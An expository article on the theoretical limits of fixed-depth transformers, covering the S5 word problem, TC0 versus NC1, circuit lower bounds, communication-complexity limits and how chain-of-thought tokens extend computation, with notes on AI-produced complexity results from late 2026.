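The AND gate works because doing α, doing β, undoing α and then undoing β has a net effect. Mathematicians call this combined operation a commutator. If the order of two operations doesn't matter, as with adding numbers, their commutator does nothing.

With four objects, each level of gate nesting leaves fewer commutators. The 24 permutations of four objects have only 12 distinct commutators. The commutators of those 12 include only four permutations, which can be applied in any order, so the next round yields only the identity, the permutation that moves nothing. With five objects, the first round reduces 120 permutations to 60, but every later round gives the same 60 again. A group that shrinks to the identity in this way is called solvable, so the group of permutations of four objects, S4, is solvable, while the group for five objects, S5, is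 not.

Solvable groups also have a structure that constant-depth circuits can exploit. Take a cardboard triangle and two instructions, "turn it clockwise by a third" and "flip it over". The triangle has six possible positions, which correspond to the six arrangements of three objects, and the order of the instructions matters. A circuit can still find the final position by counting twice:

1. For each turn, it counts the flips that came before, which determines whether the triangle was face up or face down.
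2. It adds 1 for every turn made face up and subtracts 1 for every turn made face down, since a clockwise turn of a face-down triangle is counterclockwise as seen from its front. It keeps only the remainder after division by 3.

For the sequence turn, flip, turn, turn, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The triangle ends face down, having made a net one-third turn counterclockwise, as seen from its front. Threshold gates can compute each count for all positions at once, so the depth is constant.

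Four objects need one more stage of the same kind. Their 24 permutations break down into a two-state counter, a three-state counter, and a pair of two-state counters. For five objects, the first counter again has two states, but the remaining block of 60 permutations cannot be broken down into counters. A constant-depth method for S5 that does not use counters could still exist, but by Barrington's theorem it would make TC0 equal to NC1.

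### Automata with constant-depth shortcuts

Many state-tracking tasks include steps that can't be undone, such as overwriting a stored value. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* extends the distinction between solvable and non-solvable to all finite automata. It defines a shortcut as a transformer that reproduces an automaton's states on inputs of length T using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

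Every automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T, built by combining steps in pairs, as for S5. An automaton is solvable if the permutations contained in its steps form only solvable groups. Solvable automata have shortcuts whose depth does not depend on T, and for an automaton with q states, a depth proportional to q²·log q is enough.

The constant-depth result relies on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any solvable automaton breaks down into counters that wrap around at a fixed number and memory units that hold a value until reset. Each part feeds its state forward to the next, and the number of stages depends on q but not on T. One layer of attention can handle either kind of part, by counting or by looking up the latest reset.

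The paper proves that no log-precision transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can simulate non-solvable automata unless TC0 equals NC1. If the two classes differ, as conjectured, solvability alone determines which automata a fixed-depth transformer can simulate. The Rubik's Cube, one of the paper's examples, is non-solvable because its moves can produce every even permutation of its eight corner pieces. These include the 60 even permutations of five pieces, which are what make S5 non-solvable.

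Constant depth may require an enormous width. The paper's bound on the feed-forward width includes a term of roughly q to the power 2^q, where q is the number of states. For five states, that term is about 10²². This is an upper bound, and some automata need far less. For example, two layers are enough to track a walker in a corridor who steps left or right and stays put when a wall is in the way. This holds for any length of corridor or walk, because the network can find the last time the walker was at a wall and compute the position from there.

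### Chess moves, code and stories

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, connected the S5 word problem to the more familiar tasks of following a chess game, tracking variables in a program, and tracking entities in a story. A simple table can translate permutations into steps of each task. Asking about a single object at the end is enough, because Barrington's sequences either leave every object in place or move them all.

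The translation into code is the most direct. A program assigns the values 1 to 5 to the variables a to e. Each permutation becomes one line, such as "a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, d, e", which swaps the first two values, and the task is to find the final value of a. In a story, five people can hold five different coins. Each permutation becomes at most four sentences of the form "Alice and Bob swap coins", and the task is to work out who ends up with the gold coin.

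For chess, one can put a white queen and four white rooks on the squares a1 to e1, leave a2 to e2 empty, and put white pawns on a3 to e3 so that the pieces behind them don't give check. Four moves then swap the pieces on a1 and b1:

a1–a2, b1–a1, a2–b2, b2–b1

A rook or a queen can make any of these moves, so the same four moves swap two neighbors regardless of which piece is on which square. Meanwhile, Black moves a king back and forth. Any permutation of the five pieces takes at most ten such swaps, or 40 white moves. The task is to determine where the queen is at the end.

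These problems are hard when the input describes each change but never restates the result. The list above gives only the starting and ending squares of each move, so finding the queen means following every swap. Standard chess notation names the piece that moves, so the last queen move gives its square, which one attention step could look up. The same applies to a story that repeatedly states who has the gold coin, or a program whose last line sets a to 3.

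A model may still be able to follow a real game, which rarely has more than a few hundred moves, or a short program.

### Formulas, networks and circuits

Evaluating a Boolean formula is also complete for NC1. The input is an expression such as (1 AND 0) OR NOT (0 OR 0), which equals 1. Every problem in NC1 reduces to this one because a circuit can be written as a formula by making a separate copy of a gate each time another gate uses its output. If the circuit has depth c·log₂ n and every gate has two inputs, the formula contains at most about nᶜ copies, which is polynomial.

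Graph connectivity, the question of whether a path joins two points of a network, is complete for L when links run both ways and for NL when they run one way. The S5 word problem is a special case. Its instructions can be drawn as a network with a column of five points for the starting places and another column after each instruction. A link joins each point to the point in the next column where the instruction sends its object. The links form five separate paths, so the object in place 1 ends up in place 3 exactly when a path joins the first point of the first column to the third point of the last. A transformer that could decide connectivity in one forward pass could also solve the S5 word problem, so TC0 ≠ NC1 is enough to rule out such a transformer.

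The circuit value problem is to find the output of a Boolean circuit, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. This problem is complete for P, because any polynomial-time computation can be unrolled into a circuit with one group of gates per time step. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer with 2d layers can evaluate described circuits of depth d, so the limit applies only when the depth of the described circuit can grow with the input. Rewriting such a circuit as a formula doesn't help, because gates whose outputs are used more than once must be copied, and the number of copies can grow exponentially with depth.

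Deciding whether a fact follows from a list of if-then rules and some starting facts is also complete for P. Such rules can encode a Boolean circuit. An AND gate with inputs A and B and output C becomes the rule "if A and B, then C", and an OR gate becomes the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Computing every value together with its opposite removes the need for NOT gates.

| Problem | Complete for | Weakest assumption that rules it out |
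|---|---|---|
| Combined effect of permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Value of a Boolean formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity, two-way links | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Connectivity, one-way links | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Value of a described circuit | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Whether a fact follows from if-then rules | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Whether a given context-free grammar generates a string | P | TC0 ≠ P |

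A transformer can solve the S5 word problem if it writes out intermediate steps, or if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

### Reasons to believe that TC0 and NC1 differ

The limits in the table are only as reliable as the unproved assumptions behind them.

Bill Gasarch's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives two reasons to believe that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed. The second, which Gasarch found more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of NP. He noted that some other popular conjectures, such as one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, lack this second kind of support.

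Both kinds of evidence support TC0 ≠ NC1. The second applies because a constant-depth threshold circuit for composing permutations of five objects would give one for every problem in NC1. But it is weaker evidence here than it is for P ≠ NP, because TC0 = NC1 would only give somewhat faster parallel algorithms for problems that already have fast ones, while P = NP would make tractable thousands of problems that have resisted attack for decades.

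Shallow circuits have also proved more powerful than researchers expected. Barrington's theorem disproved a conjecture that a program with a fixed number of states could not compute even the majority of n bits in polynomially many steps. Researchers did not find uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for integer division until 2001.

### The natural proofs barrier

No one has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, but this is only weak evidence that they are equal, because there is a known reason why such proofs are hard to find. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified this reason in the 1990s and called it the natural proofs barrier.

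Many proofs that small circuits of some kind cannot compute a function rely on a property that the function has and that no function computable by such circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if the property can be checked efficiently from the complete table of a function's values and a sizable share of all functions have it. Such a property amounts to a test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones.

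Cryptographers, however, design functions to defeat every such test. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit and a secret key, and without the key nobody should be able to efficiently distinguish its outputs from random bits. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidates for such functions in TC0, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems. If their candidates are secure, no natural proof can show that a function needs threshold circuits of more than polynomial size. Under standard assumptions, AC0 is too weak to contain such functions, so proofs like the one for parity remain possible there.

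The barrier applies to non-uniform circuits. Proving that uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve the S5 word problem would be enough to rule it out for a trained transformer. Proofs about uniform circuits can use diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every machine in a list gets wrong on at least one input. Allender used diagonalization to prove that log-time-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent. But the permanent is much harder than anything known to be in P, and no one has made the argument work for a problem in NC1.

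Existing results come close to a separation in one respect. *TC0 wires* describes a theorem by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks that a threshold circuit of depth d for parity needs about

n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires, with c ≈ 2.41

For a million bits, ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 2.7 million wires at depth 3 and about 1,002,000 at depth 10. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete function would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held for every c above 1 and all large enough d. Earlier, Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed that a bound of n^(1+ε) wires for Boolean formula evaluation, with the same ε > 0 at every depth, would also separate the two classes. Their proof uses the fact that a large formula can be evaluated by solving many small ones, so a slight saving, applied repeatedly, becomes a large one. A small improvement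 in the known exponents would therefore be enough for a separation, but as of August 2026 nobody had improved the constant 2.41.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 imply

In October and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled several central questions in complexity theory. None of these results separates TC0 from NC1 or shows that they are equal. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the manuscripts OpenAI had released by October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has a title about this question. One of them shows that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory, the class L, but this doesn't change what is known about how L relates to TC0. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), wrote that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given.

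In late October, both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It held that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows as

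n · log log n / √(log n)

which is eventually smaller than cn for any c. The savings come very late. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of one, the exponent is still n/2 when there are 2²⁵⁶ variables. The running time also remains far above polynomial. The algorithm therefore doesn't put 3-SAT in P, and it has no bearing on how much depth is needed for problems already in P. Within about a month there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described.

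The refutation matters here mainly as a warning. Researchers had widely believed the hypothesis and had derived many other hardness results from it. Its failure doesn't make those results false, as Fortnow noted, but it removes the reason for believing some of them. A surprising circuit for the S5 word problem would likewise remove the reason for believing the NC1 rows of the table.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of processing bits. Anthropic's proof shows that such a circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix must have size at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. This is progress on lower bounds, the type of result needed to separate TC0 from NC1. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out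 that both proofs end with a diagonalization, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

But in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the theorem does not imply even its Boolean counterpart. That counterpart would show that polynomial-size circuits with depth proportional to (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems. It would still not settle whether constant depth is enough for five objects, because counting those solutions is far harder than the five-object problem. For the same reason, a proof that P differs from NP would leave open whether TC0 differs from NC1.

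A day later, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This bound, too, is for arithmetic circuits, and Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is no such bound for Boolean circuits. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply integer matrices, so the result concerns the total number of operations, not how many must happen in sequence.

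The same OpenAI paper contains a lower bound for Boolean circuits that the company had not pointed out. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it after publication. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. Circuits with two-input gates need at least about n·(log n)^η gates to solve it, for some positive η that the proof does not specify. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear in n. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, completed a computer-checked proof of the version for ordinary Boolean circuits.

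This bound carries over to threshold circuits. A majority gate with m inputs can be replaced by a number of two-input gates proportional to m, so a threshold circuit of any depth also needs more than linearly many wires to detect duplicates. But n·(log n)^η is smaller than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large, so the bound is too weak for Allender and Koucký's theorem. Element distinctness is also in TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of items at once, so no bound on it can separate TC0 from a larger class.

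Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97 percent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, 95 percent afterward, and 96 percent after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Similarly small adjustments seem right for TC0 ≠ NC1, but the initial confidence should be lower because TC0 = NC1 would have milder consequences than P = NP. If TC0 = NC1, a fixed-depth transformer with enough padding tokens could solve the S5 word problem in one forward pass, though one without padding might still lack room for the circuit. The limits on P-complete problems would still hold as long as P is larger than NC1.

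## Limits proved without any conjecture, and what extra width buys

Some limits on a single forward pass would hold even if TC0 equaled NC1. The simplest apply to the weakest models. A transformer with either unique hard attention or constant precision can compute only functions in AC0. Parity is not in AC0, so neither type can compute it for inputs of every length.

Log-precision softmax transformers can compute parity, so proving limits on them requires a different argument. The known limits come from counting how many bits one part of a text can pass to another through attention.

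### How a few fixed bits capture hard attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved the parity result for hard attention before anyone had placed these models in AC0. Hahn adapted an idea from the circuit proofs of the 1980s, which fix some of the input bits so that most of the others stop mattering. For example, setting one input of an OR gate to 1 makes its output 1, whatever the other inputs are. Fixing bits can have a similar effect on hard attention because each head copies only from the position with the highest score. If a few fixed bits guarantee one position a high score, the head can never select a position whose best possible score is lower.

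The proof removes one layer at a time:

1. For each head at each position, rank all positions by the highest score they could reach.
2. Set a small share of the input bits at random and leave the rest free. If k is large, the fixed bits probably give at least one of the top k positions its highest possible score. The head can then select only from those k.
3. Show that some choice of fixed bits works for all heads at once. This is possible because each head shares input bits with only a limited number of others.
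4. Each vector after the first layer now depends on a bounded number of bits, so small tables can replace that layer. Repeat the steps for the next one.

After Hahn fixes some of the input bits, the output depends on at most c of the free bits, where c does not grow with n. Hahn can leave any share of the bits below 100 percent free, such as 90 percent, so once n is large enough, some free bits have no effect on the output. Flipping one of these changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong on exactly half of the strings that match the fixed bits.

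The same argument shows that hard attention cannot check whether brackets match. It doesn't apply to checking whether all bits are ones, because fixing a single bit to 0 determines the answer. A hard-attention head can solve that problem by attending to a 0 if there is one.

However, c grows very quickly with the number of layers. Each layer multiplies c by 2ᶜ·kH + 1, where H is the number of heads per layer. With one head and k as small as 10, c goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. The proof therefore has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length.

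### Why softmax attention escapes the argument

Softmax gives every position a positive weight, so fixed bits can reduce the influence of the other bits but cannot remove it. Hahn proved only that changing one input symbol changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the input length. This limits the probability a transformer can assign to its answer, but the answer can still be right.

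Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, confirmed this with a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity exactly at every length. It is an encoder, which means that every position can attend to the whole input, including later tokens. It works as follows for an input with k ones:

1. The first attention step averages over the input, which gives every position the fraction k/n.
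2. The feed-forward step at position i computes max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1), divided by n. This is 1/n if i equals k and 0 otherwise, so it marks position k.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the mark falls on position 3, so the parity is odd. The difference shrinks as 1/n², which logarithmic precision can still represent. But for 1,000 tokens and the simplest choice of constants, the transformer gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak showed that layer normalization can restore full confidence if it omits the usual small constant that prevents division by zero. With that constant, confidence still falls as the input gets longer.

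Hahn also explained why a limit on the accuracy of softmax attention would be hard to prove. A proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas would separate TC0 from NC1, which nobody has done. An unconditional limit therefore has to use some other restriction, such as few layers or a small width.

### Composing two functions in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved such a limit for a single layer. In their task, a prompt lists each person's mother and profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering means composing two functions, because the output of the first look-up is the input to the second.

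Suppose each list has m entries. Let H be the number of heads, d the number of entries in each head's output, and p the number of bits per entry. Peng and colleagues proved that one layer cannot solve the task if

H·(d + 1)·p < m·log₂ m

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which profession Xavier will need, so she has to send the whole list. There are mᵐ possible lists, and telling them apart takes m·log₂ m bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists must lead to the same message. These lists differ in at least one person's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

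A single attention layer would let them communicate. The output of a head at the question is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Faye can add up the terms for her part of the prompt and send Xavier the totals, which are d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. With H heads, this comes to H·(d + 1)·p bits. Grace does the same, and Xavier combines the totals and computes the rest of the layer himself. The limit therefore holds even if the feed-forward step can compute any function.

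For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per entry gives Faye 66,048 bits, which is too few once the lists have more than about 5,300 people. Peng and colleagues also bounded the error rate for random lists and questions. With 10,000 people, this layer must answer at least 17 percent of the questions incorrectly. This bound is much more informative than a guarantee of one wrong answer, and it applies at lengths that fit into a real model's context window. But real models have dozens of layers, and two are enough for this task if each fact occupies one token. The first layer finds John's mother, and the second finds her profession.

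The same method gives limits on comparing two strings. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) converts a one-head transformer with one p-bit output number into a protocol that checks equality with 2p bits of communication. Checking equality without error takes about as many bits as one string contains, so p must grow in proportion to the strings' length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies idealized transformers with several layers and restrictions on how they use positions. In an input of length 2N, the first half can pass at most a constant multiple of log N bits to the second, which is too few for these models to check whether the halves are identical.

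### Composition with several layers

Extending the argument to several ordinary layers is difficult, because after the first layer Faye's vectors may already contain information from Grace's part of the prompt. In an encoder, information can flow in both directions. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, showed that if every encoder with a fixed number of layers needed H·d·p to grow at least as fast as nᵉ for some task, where e is a positive constant, then constant-depth circuits for that task would need about n^(1+e/2) wires, even if their gates could compute any function of the number of ones among their inputs. Proving such a bound for encoders would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

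Chen and colleagues avoided the obstacle by studying decoders, the type of transformer in today's language models, in which information flows only forward through the text. They used a longer composition task with L tables. The first table takes a starting value, and each later table takes the previous result and one item from a query. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, then the starting value, then the query.

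Here is a small example with L = 2:

- **Hotels:** winter in Oslo, Grand; winter in Rome, Plaza; summer in Oslo, Royal; summer in Rome, Astoria.
- **Cities:** Ana, Rome; Ben, Oslo.
- **Traveler:** Ben.
- **Season:** summer.

The task is to find the hotel. Ben's city is Oslo, and the summer hotel in Oslo is the Royal.

Three layers can solve this with little width. The last position retrieves "Ben" in the first layer, "Oslo" in the second and "Royal" in the third. Each step needs one head that looks up an entry by name. If names have binary codes, the head can give an exact match a score (log n)² higher than any other, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on the match.

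Two layers are enough only if the vectors are wide. The entry "Ben, Oslo" comes after the hotel table, so in the first layer it can collect the Oslo hotels for every season, while the last position collects "Ben". In the second layer, the last position looks up Ben's entry, receives the list of hotels, and picks the one for summer. The vector has to hold one hotel per season, so a million seasons would require room for a million hotels.

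The theorem makes this precise for large tables. An L-layer decoder cannot solve the task with L tables if

H·d·p ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where n is the length of the prompt. Kolaitis and Sengupta use the word "width" for this product of heads, entries and bits. With L + 1 layers, by contrast, one head per layer is enough, with vectors whose length grows only as a power of log n. One more layer therefore reduces the required width from a power of n to a power of log n.

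The proof replaces Faye, Grace and Xavier with L + 2 people, one for each table, one for the starting value and one for the query. Each layer is a round of messages, which go only from earlier parts of the prompt to later ones. In every round, Chen and colleagues fix the messages to keep as many versions of the earlier tables as possible. The earlier tables are much longer than the later ones, so the messages describe only a small part of them and a great many versions remain. After L rounds, the person with the query has received the same messages for all the remaining versions of the hotel table. There are too many versions for them all to agree on every entry the question might need, so some answer must be wrong.

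This was the first unconditional limit on decoders with any fixed number of layers, but it rules out nothing at realistic prompt lengths. For a transformer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per entry, H·d·p is 65,536, and the limit applies only to enormously long prompts.

| Layers and tables | Width too small for the task | Prompt length at which 65,536 is too small |
|---|---|---|
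| 1 | n^(1/16) | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 2 | n^(1/256) | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |
| 3 | n^(1/4096) | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Even 2²⁵⁶ tokens is about 10⁷⁷. The one-layer theorem of Peng and colleagues applies to the same transformer when the prompt contains a few thousand facts, so several layers might also fail on prompts far shorter than 10⁷⁷ tokens, but nobody has proved this.

The direction of attention matters as well as the number of layers. Chen and colleagues showed that an encoder can solve the task for L tables with about 2·log₂ L + 1 layers, which is 13 for 64 tables, because every entry can combine look-ups in pairs, then in fours, and so on. A narrow decoder with 64 layers still fails when the tables are large enough. A one-layer decoder can also solve the task if it writes out the intermediate results.

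Later researchers have proved this kind of bound for other functions. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes a function that quantum circuits can compute with depth proportional to log log n, but that a transformer can compute only if its width is at least some fixed power of n.

### When polynomial width is enough

For any fixed number of tables, width that grows polynomially with table size removes the composition limit. In the extreme case, a single layer can use one head per position to copy the whole prompt into the last vector. Its feed-forward step can have one unit for each possible chain of results, which outputs 1 only if the prompt contains every link in that chain. With three simple tables of 100 entries each, a chain consists of a starting value and three results, so there are 100⁴, or 100 million, chains. The design is wasteful, but for three tables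 the number of units grows only as the fourth power of the table size.

The design fails when the number of tables grows with the input. The S5 word problem is a composition task of this type, since each permutation is a table with five entries and the sequence can contain any number of permutations. One object has 5ᵗ possible paths through t permutations, so the number of units grows exponentially with t.

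A better design might need fewer units, but probably still more than a polynomial number, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 at any polynomial width. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) points out that solving a problem outside TC0 therefore requires the width or the number of padding tokens to grow faster than any polynomial. This limit applies to the S5 word problem if TC0 ≠ NC1. Increasing the number of layers in proportion to log n is enough to solve that problem.

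Merrill and Sabharwal also measured what extra width buys in trained networks. They used sequences of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are as hard as S5 in the relevant sense. Six-layer transformers with vectors of length 128 to 1,024 trained on 100 million sequences. For each width w, the researchers recorded the longest sequence n on which the best network was at least 95 percent accurate. The results closely followed

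n = 7.2·log₂ w − 41.7

Each doubling of the width thus added only about seven permutations. At a width of 1,024, the formula gives a length of about 30 permutations. For 100 permutations, it gives a width of about 840,000, at which a single square weight matrix would have about 700 billion entries. A similar formula for networks of width 512 gives a depth of only 16 layers for 100 permutations.

The trend fits the theory, but it covers only four widths, and 100 permutations is far outside the measured range. The theory predicts only that width must grow faster than any polynomial, while the formula implies exponential growth. Some of the difference could come from training.

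### Storing every answer in a table

None of these limits is absolute if the input length is bounded, because a wide enough network can look up every answer in a table. Its feed-forward layer needs one unit for each input whose answer is yes. For 20-bit inputs, each unit counts the bits that match its own string and outputs 1 only if all 20 match.

A complete table for 20-bit inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 one-bit entries and takes up 128 kilobytes. For parity, half the answers are yes, so the feed-forward step needs 524,288 units. This is more than an ordinary layer has, but easy to build.

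For 200 bits, the table has 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A table for 20 bits fits in a small file, but nobody could ever build the one for 200 bits, and no training set could contain more than a negligible share of its entries.

Adding layers does not make such a table much smaller. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) studies a similar construction for continuous functions on inputs of fixed length. The construction can trade depth for width, but the product of the two is still exponential in the number of input values. Whatever the design, nearly all yes-or-no functions of 200 bits need a network whose description is about as long as the table, because there are 2 to the power 2²⁰⁰ such functions and B bits can describe at most 2ᴮ networks.

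The functions people care about usually have structure that makes a table unnecessary. Parity of 200 bits, for example, takes only 201 threshold gates. The trained networks must also have found some structure in the permutation task, because there are 60³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁵³, possible sequences of 30 even permutations, while a six-layer transformer of width 1,024 has roughly 75 million weights if its layers have the usual proportions.

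## Proofs that generated tokens lift the limit

A fixed-depth transformer that cannot solve the S5 word problem in one forward pass can solve it by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Proofs show how much a transformer can compute with a given number of these tokens, and in some cases how many it needs.

### Why rereading adds serial steps

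Within a forward pass, information only moves upward. A result computed at layer 20 can affect only layers 21 and above, at the same position or later ones. Once the result reaches the last layer, the network can only turn it into a token. The network then appends the token to the text and runs again, with the token as input to layer 1. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero, since the next pass can build on it with all its layers.

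A transformer with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can run up to L·(T + 1) layers in succession, or about 60,000 with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens. However, each token carries little information into the next pass, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Later passes can also attend to the much larger vectors at earlier positions, but this adds no depth, because a vector at layer 20 feeds only into layer 21 and above.

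### Five objects, one arrangement per token

For the S5 word problem, the transformer can write one arrangement for each permutation in the input. In the earlier example, the objects start as ABCDE and the input has three instructions.

| Pass | Latest arrangement | Instruction it looks up | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | Swap places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | Swap places 2 and 3 | BCADE |
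| 3 | BCADE | Move the last object to the front | EBCAD |

Each arrangement is a single token. In each pass, the network looks up the next instruction and uses a fixed table to combine it with the latest arrangement. This takes the same few layers however many instructions there are.

The difficult part is finding the right instruction, since pass k must attend to exactly the k-th one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solved this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. A head that gives equal weight to k tokens, one with value 1 and the rest with value 0, outputs 1/k. From such fractions, the network builds the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) for a position x, and layer normalization rescales it to length one. The rescaling cancels any common denominator, so it doesn't matter that different positions divide by different numbers. For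 two positions q and k, the dot product of the rescaled vectors is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

The score equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. On the third pass, the third instruction scores 1, the second 0.990 and the fourth 0.997, so a head that copies from the highest-scoring position retrieves the third instruction, as it should.

The same method works for any finite automaton, with the automaton's state in place of the arrangement. A transformer can therefore recognize any regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize) with n + 1 generated tokens.

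### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a tape divided into cells. At each step, its head reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighboring cell. A transformer with vectors of fixed length can't store the whole tape in one of them, and it can't change a token after writing it. Merrill and Sabharwal, adapting an earlier construction by Jorge Pérez and colleagues, let each token record only what changed in one step: the new state, the symbol written, and the direction of the move. For example, the first five tokens might record these steps:

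| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Y | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Z | Left |
| 4 | 1 | W | Left |
| 5 | 0 | X | Right |

The tokens contain the written symbols and the moves, but not the cell numbers. To carry out step 6, the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head:

1. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position. Here the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. An attention head with equal weights computes this sum, divided by the number of tokens.
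2. It finds the last visit to that cell. The layer-norm hash matches cell 1 with steps 2 and 4, and a small bonus for later positions selects step 4.
3. It reads the symbol written at that step, which is W.

The feed-forward step then applies the machine's rules to the current state and the symbol W, and the transformer writes the token for step 6. If the head has never visited the cell, no earlier position matches exactly, so the network detects the mismatch and treats the cell as blank. The input is on a separate tape, which the transformer reads by looking up the original tokens.

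The bonus for later positions has to be tiny because the scores of an exact match and a near match can differ by as little as 1/(2i⁴) for positions around i. A larger bonus could make the head attend to a recent visit to the wrong cell. Without any bonus, the head would average all the symbols ever written in the right cell.

The proof assumes saturated attention and a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the total text length. It also assumes that each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, because otherwise the best match for the current cell would be the current position. Layer normalization must be able to act on a selected part of a vector, which differs slightly from standard designs. The construction needs no position vectors, and the same weights work for inputs of every length.

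### What each number of tokens adds

Since each step of the machine takes one token, a transformer that generates t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper bound on what the transformer can do. A Turing machine can simulate it by running n + t forward passes, each of which compares one position with at most n + t others. This takes time proportional to (n + t)², up to logarithmic factors. Together with a result of Li and colleagues for short chains of thought, these bounds give the following hierarchy for log-precision transformers of fixed depth.

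| Tokens generated | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, but nothing that needs more than about quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Logarithmically many tokens add so little because a circuit can try all possible chains at once. With two possible tokens, there are 1,024 chains of length 10 and nᶜ chains of length c·log₂ n. The number is still polynomial in n for any fixed vocabulary. For each chain, the circuit checks whether the transformer would have written each token, given the tokens before it. These checks can run in parallel because every chain is already complete. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. If a single forward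 pass is in TC0, the whole computation is too. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that such a transformer stays in L, because a machine with logarithmic memory can store the short chain and recompute everything else.

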